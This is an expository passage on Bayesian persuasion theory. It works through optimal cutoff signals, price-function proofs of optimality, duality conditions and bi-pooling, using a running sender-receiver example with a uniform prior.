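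He could also split the pool above the cutoff into several messages, provided that each averages exactly 0.7. For instance, he could pair each value above 0.4 with its mirror image around 0.7, so that one message tells the receiver the offer is worth either 0.5 or 0.9, with even odds. She would know much more about the offer and still be indifferent. *Persuasion and Matching* proves that in a broad class of smoother problems the sender never needs to pool more than two states in one message.

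The version with only two messages can be better when the sender will meet the same receiver again. Renault and colleagues let the state change gradually between rounds, so what the investor learns today is still informative tomorrow. Revealing exactly how bad today's state is doesn't help the adviser now and can hurt him later. Their "greedy" policy makes investment as likely as possible in each round while disclosing as little as possible. It is optimal when there are only two states, and in many cases with more.

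Using the surplus at once can also be much worse than waiting. Their counterexample has a good state and two bad ones, B and C. With numbers chosen to fit it, the investor gains 99 in the good state, loses 1 in B and loses 99 in C. The good state starts with probability 0.02 and C with 0.98, but in every round the state has an even chance of moving to B, where it then stays. If the adviser uses his surplus at once, he can cover only as much of C as there is of the good state, so the investor invests with probability 0.04. Otherwise she learns that the state is C and never invests again. If the adviser says nothing for one round, half of the probability moves to B, which takes little surplus to cover, and he can then get her to invest with probability just over half. An adviser who values the next round half as much as this one does better to wait.

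### The test drive

The firm and the consumer in Kamenica and Gentzkow face this problem, where r is the value of the consumer's outside option. Two general results describe the firm's best signal.

The first is their Proposition 4. Suppose the receiver has an action that the sender likes least in every state. If a message under the best signal leads her to take it, she is certain it is the right action. The reason is the same as for including every state above r in the budget. If a consumer who did not buy might have valued the product at more than r, the firm could split her message into one for values above r and one for the rest. She would then buy after the first and still refuse after the second.

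Proposition 5 says that a receiver who takes the action the sender wants most is indifferent between it and another. If she strictly preferred to buy, the firm could mix in a few more consumers who should not buy, and she would still buy. (The result applies to signals that benefit the sender, and it needs a technical assumption that rules out ties in his payoff.)

Together, the propositions explain why the firm's best signal leaves buyers just indifferent between buying and not buying, and everyone else certain that they should not buy. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that a car salesman should tell some customers that a car would not suit them, because his silence will then make the others more confident that it suits them.

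These two properties do not determine the rule, because they leave open the order in which the firm should use its surplus. In the running example, suppose the firm pooled the offers above 0.7 with the very worst ones, from 0 up to about 0.068. The pool would average 0.7, so its members would be indifferent. Everyone else would have a value between 0.068 and 0.7 and would be sure not to buy. Both propositions would hold, but only 37 per cent of consumers would buy.

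### What the receiver gains

The receiver gains nothing over her outside option. She gets 0.7 if she refuses and 0.7 on average if she accepts. With full disclosure she would get 0.7 + 0.045 = 0.745. Under the sender's rule she also accepts offers between 0.4 and 0.7, and the 0.045 she loses on those cancels the 0.045 she gains on offers above 0.7.

Kamenica and Gentzkow note that the firm extracts the entire consumer surplus, but would not if it had to choose from a limited family of signals, as in earlier work. For example, a firm limited to the crude rule, which tells consumers only whether the value is above 0.5, would leave them with a gain of 0.025.

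Information from another source would help her as well. Kolotilin (2015), in *Experimental design to persuade*, studies a receiver who gets some public information besides what the sender discloses. The sender still does best to disclose only whether her utility from accepting is above a cutoff, and his payoff falls as the public information becomes more precise. Suppose in the running example that a consumer magazine reveals whether the offer is worth more than 0.5. If it is worth less, she rejects it whatever the sender discloses. If it is worth more, she expects 0.75 and accepts without any disclosure from him. Acceptance drops from 60 to 50 per cent, and she gains 0.025.

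The sender, by contrast, gains from having more information himself. If he alone could learn whether the offer was above 0.5, and nothing more, he would recommend every offer above 0.5 and about one in nine of those below. The recommended offers would average 0.7, and the receiver would accept 55.6 per cent of the time. The sender does better here than when the same fact is public, but worse than when he can learn the exact value.

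### Receivers who are easier or harder to persuade

Under the uniform prior, the best rule gives an acceptance probability of 2(1 − r) when r is at least 0.5. This is 0.8 at a reservation value of 0.6, 0.6 at 0.7 and 0.2 at 0.9. It is twice the probability under full disclosure, 1 − r, because the pool has to extend as far below r as above it. The factor depends on the prior, and is 2.25 under the density 2(1 − ω), where low values are more common.

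A rise in r also hurts the sender more under the best rule than under full disclosure. If r goes from 0.70 to 0.71, the probability of acceptance falls by one percentage point under full disclosure and by two under the best rule. The drop is larger under the best rule because the surplus shrinks and each low offer also uses up more of it.

The cutoff 2r − 1 rises with r. At r = 0.6 the sender pools all states above 0.2, and at r = 0.9 only those above 0.8. A receiver who is easier to persuade therefore learns less. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Censorship as Optimal Persuasion*, reach the same conclusion in a more general model, which they apply to government censorship of the media.

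When r falls to 0.5, the cutoff reaches 0 and the sender pools every state. If r is lower still, the surplus from the states above r more than covers the states below it. At r = 0.4, the states above r create a surplus of 0.18 and those below use only 0.08. The sender discloses nothing, the receiver always accepts, and her posterior mean stays at 0.5, so the atom is above r. She gains 0.1 over her outside option, all of it from the prior, whereas full disclosure would give her a gain of 0.18.

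Silence is one of several optimal policies in this case. With r = 0.4, the sender could also reveal whether the offer is above 0.8, because offers below 0.8 average 0.4 and the receiver would accept them too. But he has no reason to do so. Renault and colleagues prove that he still has no reason to disclose when he will meet her again, since he can always disclose tomorrow anything he could disclose today.

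### When some acceptances are worth more than others

So far the sender has earned the same from every acceptance. Now suppose that he gains g(ω) > 0 when the receiver accepts in state ω, as a dealer might who has a larger margin on some cars than on others. The receiver's condition does not change, so the budget is the same. What changes is that he should compare the cost of each low state with what it brings him. *Information Design with Unknown Prior* (2024) treats the problem as a fractional knapsack, where each low state has a value (the sender's gain) and a weight (the receiver's loss). The sender takes the states in descending order of

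g(ω) / (r − ω)

until the surplus runs out. When g is constant, this order runs from r downwards and gives the cutoff rule.

The best rule can stay the same even if the sender's gain from acceptance varies with the state. If g(ω) = 1 − ω, the sender gains most from acceptance in the lowest states, but with r = 0.7 the ratio is 1 + 0.3/(0.7 − ω), which is still highest just below 0.7, so the cutoff remains 0.4. The same holds for any positive gain that is linear in the state, because the sender's total gain then depends only on how often the receiver accepts and on the average state when she does, and that average is fixed at r.

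With g(ω) = (1 − ω)², the sender's gain rises faster as the offers get worse, and the order does change.

| Value of offer | Sender's gain | Surplus used | Ratio | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 1.60 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.25 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.3 | 1.20 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.5 | 1.28 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.43 | Yes |

The ratio is very large just below 0.7, falls to its lowest point at 0.4 and rises again as the state approaches 0, so the sender uses his surplus at both ends. He recommends acceptance in states where the ratio is above a level chosen so that the total loss is 0.045. That level is about 1.39, and the accepted states are roughly [0, 0.05] and [0.56, 1]. An offer worth 0.03 therefore gets a recommendation and an offer worth 0.5 doesn't.

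The receiver accepts 49 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent under the cutoff rule, but the sender earns more on average, 0.078 rather than 0.072. Her posterior mean after "accept" is still 0.7. If it were higher, the sender could gain by recommending acceptance more often, since he benefits from acceptance in every state. Proposition 4 also holds, because all the refused offers are worth less than 0.56.

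The ratio at which he stops is an exchange rate between the receiver's surplus and his own gain, and it applies to high states too. If acceptance costs him something in a state above r, he should still recommend it as long as his loss is less than 1.39 times the surplus, ω − r, that the state provides. (The rate itself depends on the gains in all the other states, so he would have to recalculate it.)

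Rules that pool the worst with the best also arise in models of bank regulation. *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) studies a regulator that has information about banks. Disclosure can destroy banks' opportunities to share risk, but sometimes they can't share risk without it. A cutoff rule is best under some conditions, and under others the best rule has several cutoffs or is not monotone. *Persuasion and Matching* describes one such rule. Among the banks the regulator wants to receive funding, it pools the weakest with the strongest, then the less weak with the less strong. The pairing matters because the weakest and strongest receive the most funding. By contrast, a sender facing one receiver with two actions and a known threshold can put all the accepted states into one message, so he only has to decide which states to include.

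## Proving a rule optimal with a price function

The tangent argument works for a threshold because the sender's payoff depends on one slope of the signal's curve. Other payoff functions need a different proof. Dworczak and Martini give one for payoffs that depend only on the posterior mean. It uses a convex function p that is never below the payoff function v. No signal can earn the sender more than the average of p over the prior, so a signal that earns exactly this average is optimal.

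### The test

Let G be the distribution of posterior means that a proposed signal produces. A function p is a *price function* for G if it meets four conditions, which Arieli and colleagues restate as follows:

1. p(x) ≥ v(x) at every posterior mean x from 0 to 1.
2. p is convex.
3. p(x) = v(x) at every x in the support of G, which means, roughly, at every mean that the signal produces.
4. p has the same average under G as under the prior, or E_G[p] = E_F[p].

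Dworczak and Martini's verification theorem states that if some signal produces G, and G has a price function, then G is optimal. To prove it, let H be the distribution that any other signal produces. Then:

- E_H[v] ≤ E_H[p], because p is never below v.
- E_H[p] ≤ E_F[p], because p is convex and H is a mean-preserving contraction of F.
- E_G[v] = E_G[p] = E_F[p], by conditions 3 and 4.

Together these give E_H[v] ≤ E_G[v]. The second line holds because pooling replaces several states with their average, and a convex function's value at the average of several points is at most the average of its values at those points. For example, pooling two equally likely offers worth 0.2 and 0.8 replaces both with 0.5. If p(x) = x², the average of p over the two offers is 0.34, while p(0.5) = 0.25.

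For the running example, take

p(x) = max(0, (x − 0.4)/0.3).

This function is 0 up to 0.4 and then rises linearly, passing through 1 at x = 0.7 and reaching 2 at x = 1. It is convex and never below v. Under the uniform prior, 60 per cent of offers are worth more than 0.4, and p averages 1 over them, so E_F[p] = 0.6. Therefore, no signal can get the offer accepted more than 60 per cent of the time.

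The best rule produces a mean of 0.7 with probability 0.6 and otherwise a mean of 0.4 or less. At all of these means p equals v, and E_G[p] is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the rule passes the test. The calculation is the same whether the sender reveals or pools offers below 0.4, so the same price function works for both versions.

### The general formula

For a threshold r and a cutoff ω*, the price function is

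p(x) = max(0, (x − ω*)/(r − ω*)),

with a slope of 1/(r − ω*) above the cutoff. The conditions leave little choice. The function must be 0 at the means where the receiver refuses and 1 at r, and it must be straight over the states that the sender pools.

If the states above ω* average r, p averages (r − ω*)/(r − ω*) = 1 over them. The average of p over the whole prior is therefore 1 − F(ω*), the probability of acceptance. This proves the cutoff rule optimal for every prior with a density, provided the prior mean is below r and some states lie above r.

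The formula also works with finitely many states if ω* is the state at which the surplus runs out. For Renault and colleagues' investor, whose threshold is 0, that state is the loss of 4, so p(x) = (x + 4)/4. The prices are 1.5 for the gain of 2, 0.75 for the loss of 1 and 0 for the loss of 4. They average 0.75, which is how often she invests. For the prosecutor, p(x) = 2x, so an innocent defendant has a price of 0 and a guilty one a price of 2. The prices of the 30 guilty defendants add up to 60, which is the number of convictions.

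If the prior mean is already at or above r, the constant function p(x) = 1 shows that silence is optimal.

### What the prices measure

The price of a state is the amount that one more offer in that state adds to the probability of acceptance. In the running example, an offer worth 1 has a price of 2, because the receiver accepts it and its surplus of 0.3 lets her accept one more offer worth 0.4. An offer worth 0.5 has a price of 1/3, because including it uses 0.2 of surplus that could otherwise have covered two-thirds of an offer worth 0.4. Offers below 0.4 have a price of 0. Above 0.4, the price has a slope of 3.33, which is the number of acceptances that one more unit of surplus would add.

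Dworczak and Kolotilin prove the general version of this. Optimal prices form a "supergradient" of the sender's best payoff at the prior, which means they give a linear estimate of his best payoff under other priors that is never too low. If the worst 1 per cent of offers in the running example all became worth 1, the estimated acceptance rate would be 62 per cent, and the true maximum would be 61.98 per cent.

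The estimate remains an upper bound for large changes in the prior, because the first two lines of the proof hold for any prior. If the prior's density is 2ω, the prices for the uniform prior average 0.96, while the best rule achieves 0.938. If the density is 2(1 − ω), they average 0.24, while the best rule achieves 0.203. In both cases, the optimal prices for the new prior have a different slope, and their average equals the value the best rule achieves.

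### The persuasion economy

Dworczak and Martini call p a price function because they treat the sender as a consumer in a market where the goods are posterior means. In the running example, his endowment is one unit of offers spread evenly from 0 to 1. A single firm can garble the state by buying offers of different values and turning them into a pool with their average value. The sender sells his endowment for 0.6 and buys posterior means with the money.

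At these prices, a mean of 0.7 costs 1 and brings him 1. A mean of 0.75 also brings him 1 but costs 1.17. A mean of 0.5 costs 0.33 and brings him nothing, and means up to 0.4 are free. No mean brings him more than it costs, so his payoff cannot exceed his income of 0.6. He gets a payoff of exactly 0.6 by buying 0.6 units of the mean 0.7 and making up the remaining 0.4 units with free means.

The firm can supply exactly this. If it buys equal amounts of offers worth 0.5 and 0.9, it pays 0.33 and 1.67, or 1 on average, and breaks even by selling the pool as a mean of 0.7 for 1. To make the same mean from offers worth 0.2 and 1, it would need 37.5 per cent of its offers to be worth 0.2 and 62.5 per cent to be worth 1. Each unit would then cost it 1.25, so it would make a loss.

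The sender and the firm are both doing as well as they can at these prices, and supply matches demand, so the market is in a Walrasian equilibrium. The verification theorem corresponds to the first welfare theorem, by which such an equilibrium cannot be improved on. The converse, that an optimal signal has prices that support it, corresponds to the second welfare theorem and, like that theorem, needs extra assumptions.

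Dworczak and Kolotilin instead describe a producer who owns the states and can turn them into income by pooling them. A wholesaler wants to buy the whole stock for as little as possible, but his prices must be high enough that the producer could never earn more by pooling states than by selling them to him. He may as well offer convex prices, because if his price for a mean of 0.5 were higher than the average of his prices for 0.2 and 0.8, the producer would pool equal amounts of those two states before selling.

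The wholesaler's problem, the *dual* of the sender's, is to choose a convex p that is never below v and makes E_F[p] as small as possible. In the running example, he could offer prices that are 0 up to some point c and then rise linearly, passing through 1 at 0.7.

| Prices start to rise at c | Slope | Cost of the whole stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 0.714 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 3.33 | 0.6 |
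| 0.5 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 0.8 |

For each c, the expected value of p under the prior is an upper bound on the probability of acceptance, and the sender can reach the lowest of these bounds. With c = 0, p is a straight line, and the bound is 0.714, the same as from concavifying the payoff over means. Letting p bend at 0.4 lowers the bound to 0.6.

### Kinks and straight stretches

Because E_G[p] must equal E_F[p], the sender may only pool states in ways that leave the average of p unchanged. He can do this exactly when p is straight over the whole range of the pooled states. In the running example, p is flat from 0 to 0.4 and straight from 0.4 to 1, with a kink at 0.4. The sender can therefore pool states on the same side of the kink, but he loses something if he mixes states from both sides.

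Pooling is also necessary above the cutoff, because p equals v there only at 0.7. The sender therefore has to pool those states so that every posterior mean is exactly 0.7. Below the cutoff p equals v everywhere, so he can either reveal or pool those states. If p were strictly convex there and equal to v, he would have to reveal them.

*Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) states the same condition using the integral constraint on posterior means. Wherever that constraint is slack, p must be straight, so p can bend only where the signal's curve touches the full-information curve. The best rule's curve touches the parabola at 0.4, where p bends. The paper uses this condition to test whether observed disclosures could have come from a sender maximizing some payoff.

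A single price function also describes every optimal signal, because any signal that earns 0.6 must satisfy the first two lines of the proof with equality. In the running example, the signal's posterior means must lie in [0, 0.4] or equal 0.7, and it must not mix offers below 0.4 with offers above it.

### Rejecting a wrong rule

The crude rule produces means of 0.25 and 0.75, so a price function p for it would have to equal 0 at 0.25 and 1 at 0.75. It would also have to be at least 1 everywhere from 0.7 to 1, which would make 0.75 a local minimum. Since p is convex, this would also be its global minimum, so p would be at least 1 everywhere. That contradicts p being 0 at 0.25, so the crude rule has no price function.

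The correct price function also shows why the crude rule earns only 0.5, which is 0.1 less than the best rule. The crude rule loses 0.083 because half the time it produces a mean of 0.75, which has a price of 1.17, when a mean of 0.7 would bring the same payoff at a price of 1. It loses the other 0.017 by pooling offers between 0.4 and 0.5 with worse ones.

The next table applies p(x) = max(0, (x − 0.4)/0.3) to this rule and four other proposals. The second one pools the offers above 0.7 with the worst offers and pools the refused offers with each other.

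| Means (probability) | p = v at every mean? | E_G[p] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (50%), 0.75 (50%) | No | 0.583 | Feasible, not optimal |
| 0.384 (63%), 0.7 (37%) | Yes | 0.37 | Feasible, not optimal |
| 0 (28.6%), 0.7 (71.4%) | Yes | 0.714 | Not feasible |
| 0 (20%), 0.4 (20%), 0.7 (60%) | Yes | 0.6 | Not feasible |
| 0.2 (40%), 0.7 (60%) | Yes | 0.6 | Optimal |

The second proposal produces only means at which p equals v, but it falls well below 0.6 because it mixes offers from both sides of the kink. The third exceeds 0.6, which is impossible for any signal.

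The fourth distribution meets all four conditions, but no signal can produce it. It puts probability 0.2 on a mean of 0, while even the worst 20 per cent of offers average 0.1. The theorem applies only to distributions that some signal can produce, so a proof must check that separately.

### When a price function exists

For an ordinary threshold, the formula supplies p and there is no need for a theorem about existence. Such a theorem matters when nobody has yet found p, or when someone wants to reject a rule because it has no price function. (Rejecting the crude rule on these grounds was legitimate because another signal does have a price function, and any optimal signal would have to share it.)

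The first two lines of the proof establish *weak duality*, which means that every convex function above v gives an upper bound on the sender's payoff. There is no *duality gap* when these bounds come as close as we like to the best payoff. *Strong duality* also requires that some signal reach the best payoff and some function p reach the lowest bound.

Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that there is no duality gap if v is bounded and upper semicontinuous. Upper semicontinuity means that v takes the higher of the two values at a jump, so an indifferent receiver must accept. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (2026) relies on this theorem in a model where bidders can verify information at a cost.

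To guarantee that p exists, Dworczak and Kolotilin assume that v is *Lipschitz*, meaning that its slope never exceeds some fixed number. A payoff that jumps at r is not Lipschitz, since it rises by 1 over an arbitrarily small step. They need a strong assumption partly because their theorem also covers states with several attributes. With three or more attributes, a payoff with jumps may have optimal prices for the states that no continuous convex function can extend to posterior means.

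When the state is a single number, Dizdar and Kovac (2020), in *A simple proof of strong duality in the linear persuasion problem*, prove that p exists under conditions slightly weaker than Dworczak and Martini's. As Arieli and colleagues state them, v must be bounded and upper semicontinuous, and it must be Lipschitz on some short interval at each end of the range, so it can still jump in the interior. With r = 0.7, v is flat near 0 and near 1, so the running example qualifies. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) uses the weaker conditions because its problem may not satisfy Dworczak and Martini's.

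The conditions fail if the jump is at the end of the range. Suppose that r = 1 and the prior is uniform. The receiver accepts only if she is certain that the offer is worth 1, which happens with probability zero, so every signal earns the sender 0. A price function would need an average of 0 under the prior and a value of at least 1 at x = 1. No continuous p satisfies both, because a continuous function that is at least 1 at x = 1 is also positive just below it.

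Some functions still come close. The function max(0, (x − c)/(1 − c)) has an average of (1 − c)/2, which is 0.05 for c = 0.9 and 0.005 for c = 0.99. The bounds approach 0 as c approaches 1, so there is no duality gap, but the slopes are 10 and 100 and grow without limit. The slope of the price function also grows without limit as the threshold r approaches 1. Under the uniform prior it is 1/(1 − r), which is 3.33 at r = 0.7, 10 at r = 0.9 and 100 at r = 0.99.

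Dworczak and Kolotilin trace the problem to how fast the sender's best payoff can change with the prior, and prove that a Lipschitz price function exists exactly when this payoff has "bounded steepness". This means a small change in the prior cannot raise the payoff by more than a fixed multiple of the change's size, measured by how much probability moves and how far. With r = 1, suppose that every offer between 0.99 and 1 became worth exactly 1. One per cent of offers would move by 0.005 on average, a change of size 0.00005, and the probability of acceptance would rise from 0 to 0.01, which is 200 times the size of the change. For offers between 0.999 and 1 the ratio is 2,000. Dworczak and Kolotilin compare this unbounded steepness to the graph of √x, which is vertical at 0, so no line with a finite slope can touch it there from above.

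With finitely many states, all of positive probability, the steepness is bounded and a price function always exists. For example, if half of all offers are worth 0 and half are worth 1, then p(x) = x works even at r = 1. Its average is 0.5, which equals the share of offers accepted under full disclosure.

How serious the failure is depends on which functions count as prices. Dworczak and Martini require p to be continuous, and Dworczak and Kolotilin require it to be Lipschitz. Dworczak and Kolotilin allowed any continuous p in an early draft, but found no economic application that needed this. Arieli and colleagues state the four conditions without either requirement. Under their conditions, the payoff function for r = 1 is its own price function. It is 0 everywhere except at the endpoint, where it jumps to 1, and it is still convex because a convex function may jump up at an endpoint of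 its domain. Its average under the uniform prior is 0, and the three-line proof works.

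## When the sender also cares about beliefs above or below the threshold

So far the sender's payoff has been flat on both sides of the jump at 0.7, so he has cared only whether the receiver's expectation reaches that threshold. Many senders also care how far above or below it the expectation is. A customer who doesn't buy a product but thinks fairly well of it may come back, and one who buys it with enthusiasm may buy a second. The payoffs below add one such concern at a time to the running example, keeping the uniform prior and the reservation value of 0.7.

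### Convex below the threshold

Suppose v(m) = m² when the posterior mean m is below 0.7, and v(m) = 1 when m is at least 0.7. This could describe a seller whose customers sometimes return after declining to buy, if each improvement in their opinion matters more to the seller than the last.

In the basic problem, the sender was indifferent between revealing and pooling the offers worth less than 0.4. Now he prefers to reveal them, because he then earns ω² on each, which averages 0.053. If he pools them, the receiver's mean is 0.2 and the sender earns 0.04 on each.

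| Rule | Sender's payoff |
|---|---|
| Reveal nothing | 0.25 |
| Reveal everything | 0.414 |
| Pool above 0.4, pool below 0.4 | 0.616 |
| Pool above 0.4, reveal below 0.4 | 0.621 |

The last rule is optimal. Its price function is p(x) = x² up to 0.4, followed by the straight line through (0.4, 0.16) and (0.7, 1). The slope of p rises from 0.8 to 2.8 at 0.4, so p is convex. It is never below v, and its average under the prior is 0.021 + 0.6 = 0.621, which equals the sender's expected payoff under the rule.

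Because p is strictly convex below 0.4, every optimal signal reveals the offers in that range. Upper censorship was one of many optimal policies when v was flat, but now it gives the only optimal distribution of posterior means.

The cutoff is still 0.4. When the receiver accepts an offer worth ω, the sender now gains 1 − ω² instead of 1, because he would have earned ω² from a refusal. His gain per unit of surplus used is (1 − ω²)/(0.7 − ω), which is 3.75 for an offer worth 0.5, 2.8 at 0.4 and 2.28 at 0.3. Because this ratio rises as ω approaches 0.7, he should still start with the offers closest to 0.7, and the surplus still runs out at 0.4.

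The same is true of any payoff that is increasing and convex below r and flat above it. The ratio is the slope of the line from the payoff at ω to the top of the jump, and for a convex payoff this slope rises with ω. The payoff does not need to jump at r. If v were m² up to 0.7 and stayed at 0.49 after that, the same rule would be best, and the sender would earn 0.315 instead of 0.261 under full disclosure.

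### Rising above the threshold

Now let v be 0 below 0.7 and 1 + k(m − 0.7) from 0.7 upwards. A dealer would have this payoff if he earned 1 on an offer worth 0.7 and k more for each unit of value above that.

The sender can now either use all his surplus to get worse offers accepted, as before, or leave some unused, so that the receiver's mean after "accept" is above 0.7. His payoff is the probability of acceptance plus k times the unused surplus. At a cutoff of 0.4, using surplus raises the probability of acceptance by 1/0.3 = 3.33 per unit, as in the basic problem. As long as k is below 3.33, he does best to use all of it, and the atom stays at 0.7.

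If k is higher, he stops sooner, at the offer for which 1/(0.7 − ω) = k. The cutoff is then 0.7 − 1/k.

| k | Cutoff | Mean after "accept" | Probability of acceptance | Payoff | Payoff under full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.435 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.75 |

At k = 5, the best rule is to tell the receiver only whether the offer is worth more than 0.5. This rule leaves the receiver an expected surplus of 0.025, which does nothing for a sender who cares only about acceptance. Here it adds 0.125 to the sender's payoff, more than the 0.1 he loses when the probability of acceptance falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The price function p(x) = max(0, 5(x − 0.5)) confirms that the rule is optimal, since its average under the prior is 0.625, the sender's payoff under the rule.

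This is consistent with the earlier result that a gain which is positive and linear in the state does not change the cutoff. The dealer's gain on an accepted offer worth ω is 1 + k(ω − 0.7). At k = 5, he loses money on any offer worth less than 0.5. When k is below 3.33, he profits on every offer worth at least 0.4.

When his payoff is linear above 0.7, the sender can also divide the accepted offers among messages as he likes, provided that every message leaves the receiver with a mean of at least 0.7. For example, he could reveal each offer above 0.9 and pool those between 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.7. His payoff would still be 0.625.

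### A test for the atom on the threshold

The same comparison works for other payoffs. Let ω* be the cutoff at which the pooled states average r, and suppose the sender drops a few states at ω* from the pool. He loses v(r) − v(ω*) on each. The pool also keeps the surplus r − ω* that each of them was using, and this is worth r − ω* times v′(r+), the slope of v just above r. He should therefore leave the whole pool at r if

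(v(r) − v(ω*)) / (r − ω*) ≥ v′(r+).

The left-hand side is the slope of the line from the cutoff to the top of the jump. In the running example this slope is 3.33 and v′(r+) is 0. When v is m² below the threshold, the slope is 2.8 and v′(r+) is still 0. When v is 0 below r and the prior is uniform, the slope is 1/(1 − r), which rises from 2.5 at r = 0.6 to 10 at r = 0.9. A sender with a commission is therefore more likely to hold a receiver to exact indifference when the receiver's reservation value is high.

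The formula assumes that the sender loses nothing by revealing the states just below the cutoff. If he does better by pooling them, the formula must use the price of a state at the cutoff instead of v(ω*), and that price may be higher.

Comparing slopes at r is enough when v is straight or concave above r, because the extended line then stays above v. If v is strictly concave there and the test fails, the optimal policy pools all the accepted states together, with a mean above r. For v(m) = 1 + 5(m − 0.7) − 5(m − 0.7)², the cutoff is about 0.48 and the pool's mean is about 0.74.

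If v curves upwards above r, it can pass the slope test at r even when the sender shouldn't pool the best offers. Take v(m) = 1 + 25(m − 0.7)². Its slope at 0.7 is 0, so it passes the test, but v(1) is 3.25 and the extended line reaches only 2. The sender gains more by revealing the best offers than by using their surplus to lift worse offers to the threshold. He should reveal every offer above 0.9 and pool those between 0.5 and 0.9 at a mean of 0.7. This earns 0.658, compared with 0.6 if he pools everything above 0.4. The atom is still on the threshold, but its probability has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4.

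*The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2026) proves that making the sender's payoff more convex by adding a convex function, such as the commission above, never makes him choose strictly less informative signals. The new signal may not be more informative, though. For example, a sender who uses two messages produces means of 0.2 and 0.7 without a commission and 0.25 and 0.75 at k = 5. Neither pair is a mean-preserving contraction of the other, because both means are higher at k = 5. If he reveals everything below the cutoff in both cases, the rule at k = 5 is more informative.

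### Concave below the threshold

The cutoff rule can fail altogether when the payoff is concave below r. Let v(m) = 1.4m − m² below 0.7 and v(m) = 0.49 + J from 0.7 upwards, where J is the size of the jump. The lower part equals 0.49 − (0.7 − m)², so the sender's payoff falls faster and faster as the receiver's opinion gets worse. The sender might be a seller who must keep dealing with customers who refuse to buy.

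If the sender says nothing, the receiver's mean is 0.5 and his payoff is 0.45. To get any acceptances, he has to raise her mean to 0.7 some of the time, which lowers it the rest of the time. If he raises it with a small probability ε, his payoff in those cases rises from 0.45 to 0.49 + J, a gain of 0.04 + J. In the other cases, her mean falls by about 0.2ε, which lowers his payoff by about 0.08ε because v has a slope of 0.4 at 0.5. His net gain is about (J − 0.04)ε, so silence is best when the jump J is 0.04 or less.

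With a larger jump, the sender should produce two means, 0.7 and some lower mean z. The best z is 0.7 − √J, where a straight line from the top of the jump is tangent to the curve below.

| Jump J | Means (probability) | Payoff | Payoff from silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.5 (100%) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.09 | 0.4 (67%), 0.7 (33%) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 0.16 | 0.3 (50%), 0.7 (50%) | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 (40%), 0.7 (60%) | 0.54 | 0.45 |
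| 0.36 | 0.2 (40%), 0.7 (60%) | 0.606 | 0.45 |

At J = 0.16, the price function is the straight line p(x) = 0.09 + 0.8x. It equals v at 0.3, where both are 0.33, and at 0.7, where both are 0.65, and it is above v everywhere else. Its average under the prior is 0.09 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.49. The two means, 0.3 and 0.7, lie on either side of the midpoint and are only 0.4 apart, so they pass the feasibility test for a uniform prior. The rule is therefore optimal, and because the line touches v at no other point, no other pair of probabilities or means is optimal.

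No cutoff produces these means. Under a uniform prior, telling the receiver whether the offer is above or below a cutoff always gives two means exactly 0.5 apart. To bring them closer together, the sender must give the "refuse" message to some offers that are better than some of those he recommends. The nearest cutoff rules earn less:

- The basic rule, which pools above 0.4 and pools below it, earns 0.486.
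- Upper censorship, which reveals the offers below 0.4, earns 0.481.
- A cutoff at 0.5 earns 0.469.

The basic rule gets 60 per cent of offers accepted, the most that any signal can achieve, but the receiver's mean when she refuses is 0.2. The sender does better with 50 per cent acceptance and a mean of 0.3 among the refusals. A sender who cared only about acceptance would never use surplus on offers far below 0.7, but this sender does because removing them from the refused group raises her mean for the rest.

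Once J exceeds 0.25, the touching point falls below 0.2, and no signal can produce the two means, because they would be more than half the interval apart. The sender then goes back to the cutoff of 0.4, with means of 0.2 and 0.7, and a bigger jump changes only his payoff. For J = 0.36, the straight line through the top of the jump gives a bound of 0.61, but the best he can do is 0.606. The price function that proves this is 0.04 + x up to 0.4 and then rises with a slope of 1.37.

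### Why two means are enough

The rule for J = 0.16 is an example of *bi-pooling*, in which the sender pools an interval of states into two posterior means. Arieli and colleagues define a bi-pooling distribution by a collection of non-overlapping intervals. The sender reveals the state outside the intervals and produces at most two means inside each one. All the optimal rules so far fit this description. When m² is below the threshold, for instance, there is a single interval from 0.4 to 1, with one mean. At J = 0.16, the interval is the whole range and has two means.

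They prove that some optimal distribution has this form whenever the payoff function is upper semicontinuous and the prior has no atoms. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, reached the same result independently. An earlier result by Ozan Candogan covers payoffs that rise in steps, such as the basic threshold payoff.

Both proofs rely on *extreme points*. A feasible distribution is extreme if it is not an average of two other feasible distributions. The sender's expected payoff is linear in the distribution he chooses, so if a distribution is an average of two others, one of them gives him at least as high a payoff. Bauer's maximum principle then implies that some extreme point is always optimal. The proofs therefore only need to show that an extreme point never has three means in one interval.

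Suppose that J = 0.16 and the sender produces means of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 per cent, which earns him 0.47. If he split the probability on 0.5 equally between 0.3 and 0.7, he would have the best rule and earn 0.49. If he instead merged 0.3 and 0.7 into 0.5, he would disclose nothing and earn 0.45. The three-mean rule is halfway between these two rules, and so is its payoff, so it can never be better than both.

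With other numbers, the sender may not be able to move all the probability, but he can move a little in either direction as long as the signal's curve lies strictly below the full-information curve throughout the interval. The two moves have equal and opposite effects on his payoff, so at least one does not lower it. He can continue in that direction until one of the means has no probability left or the two curves touch. If they touch, no message mixes states from the two sides of that point, so he can treat each side as a separate interval and repeat the process.

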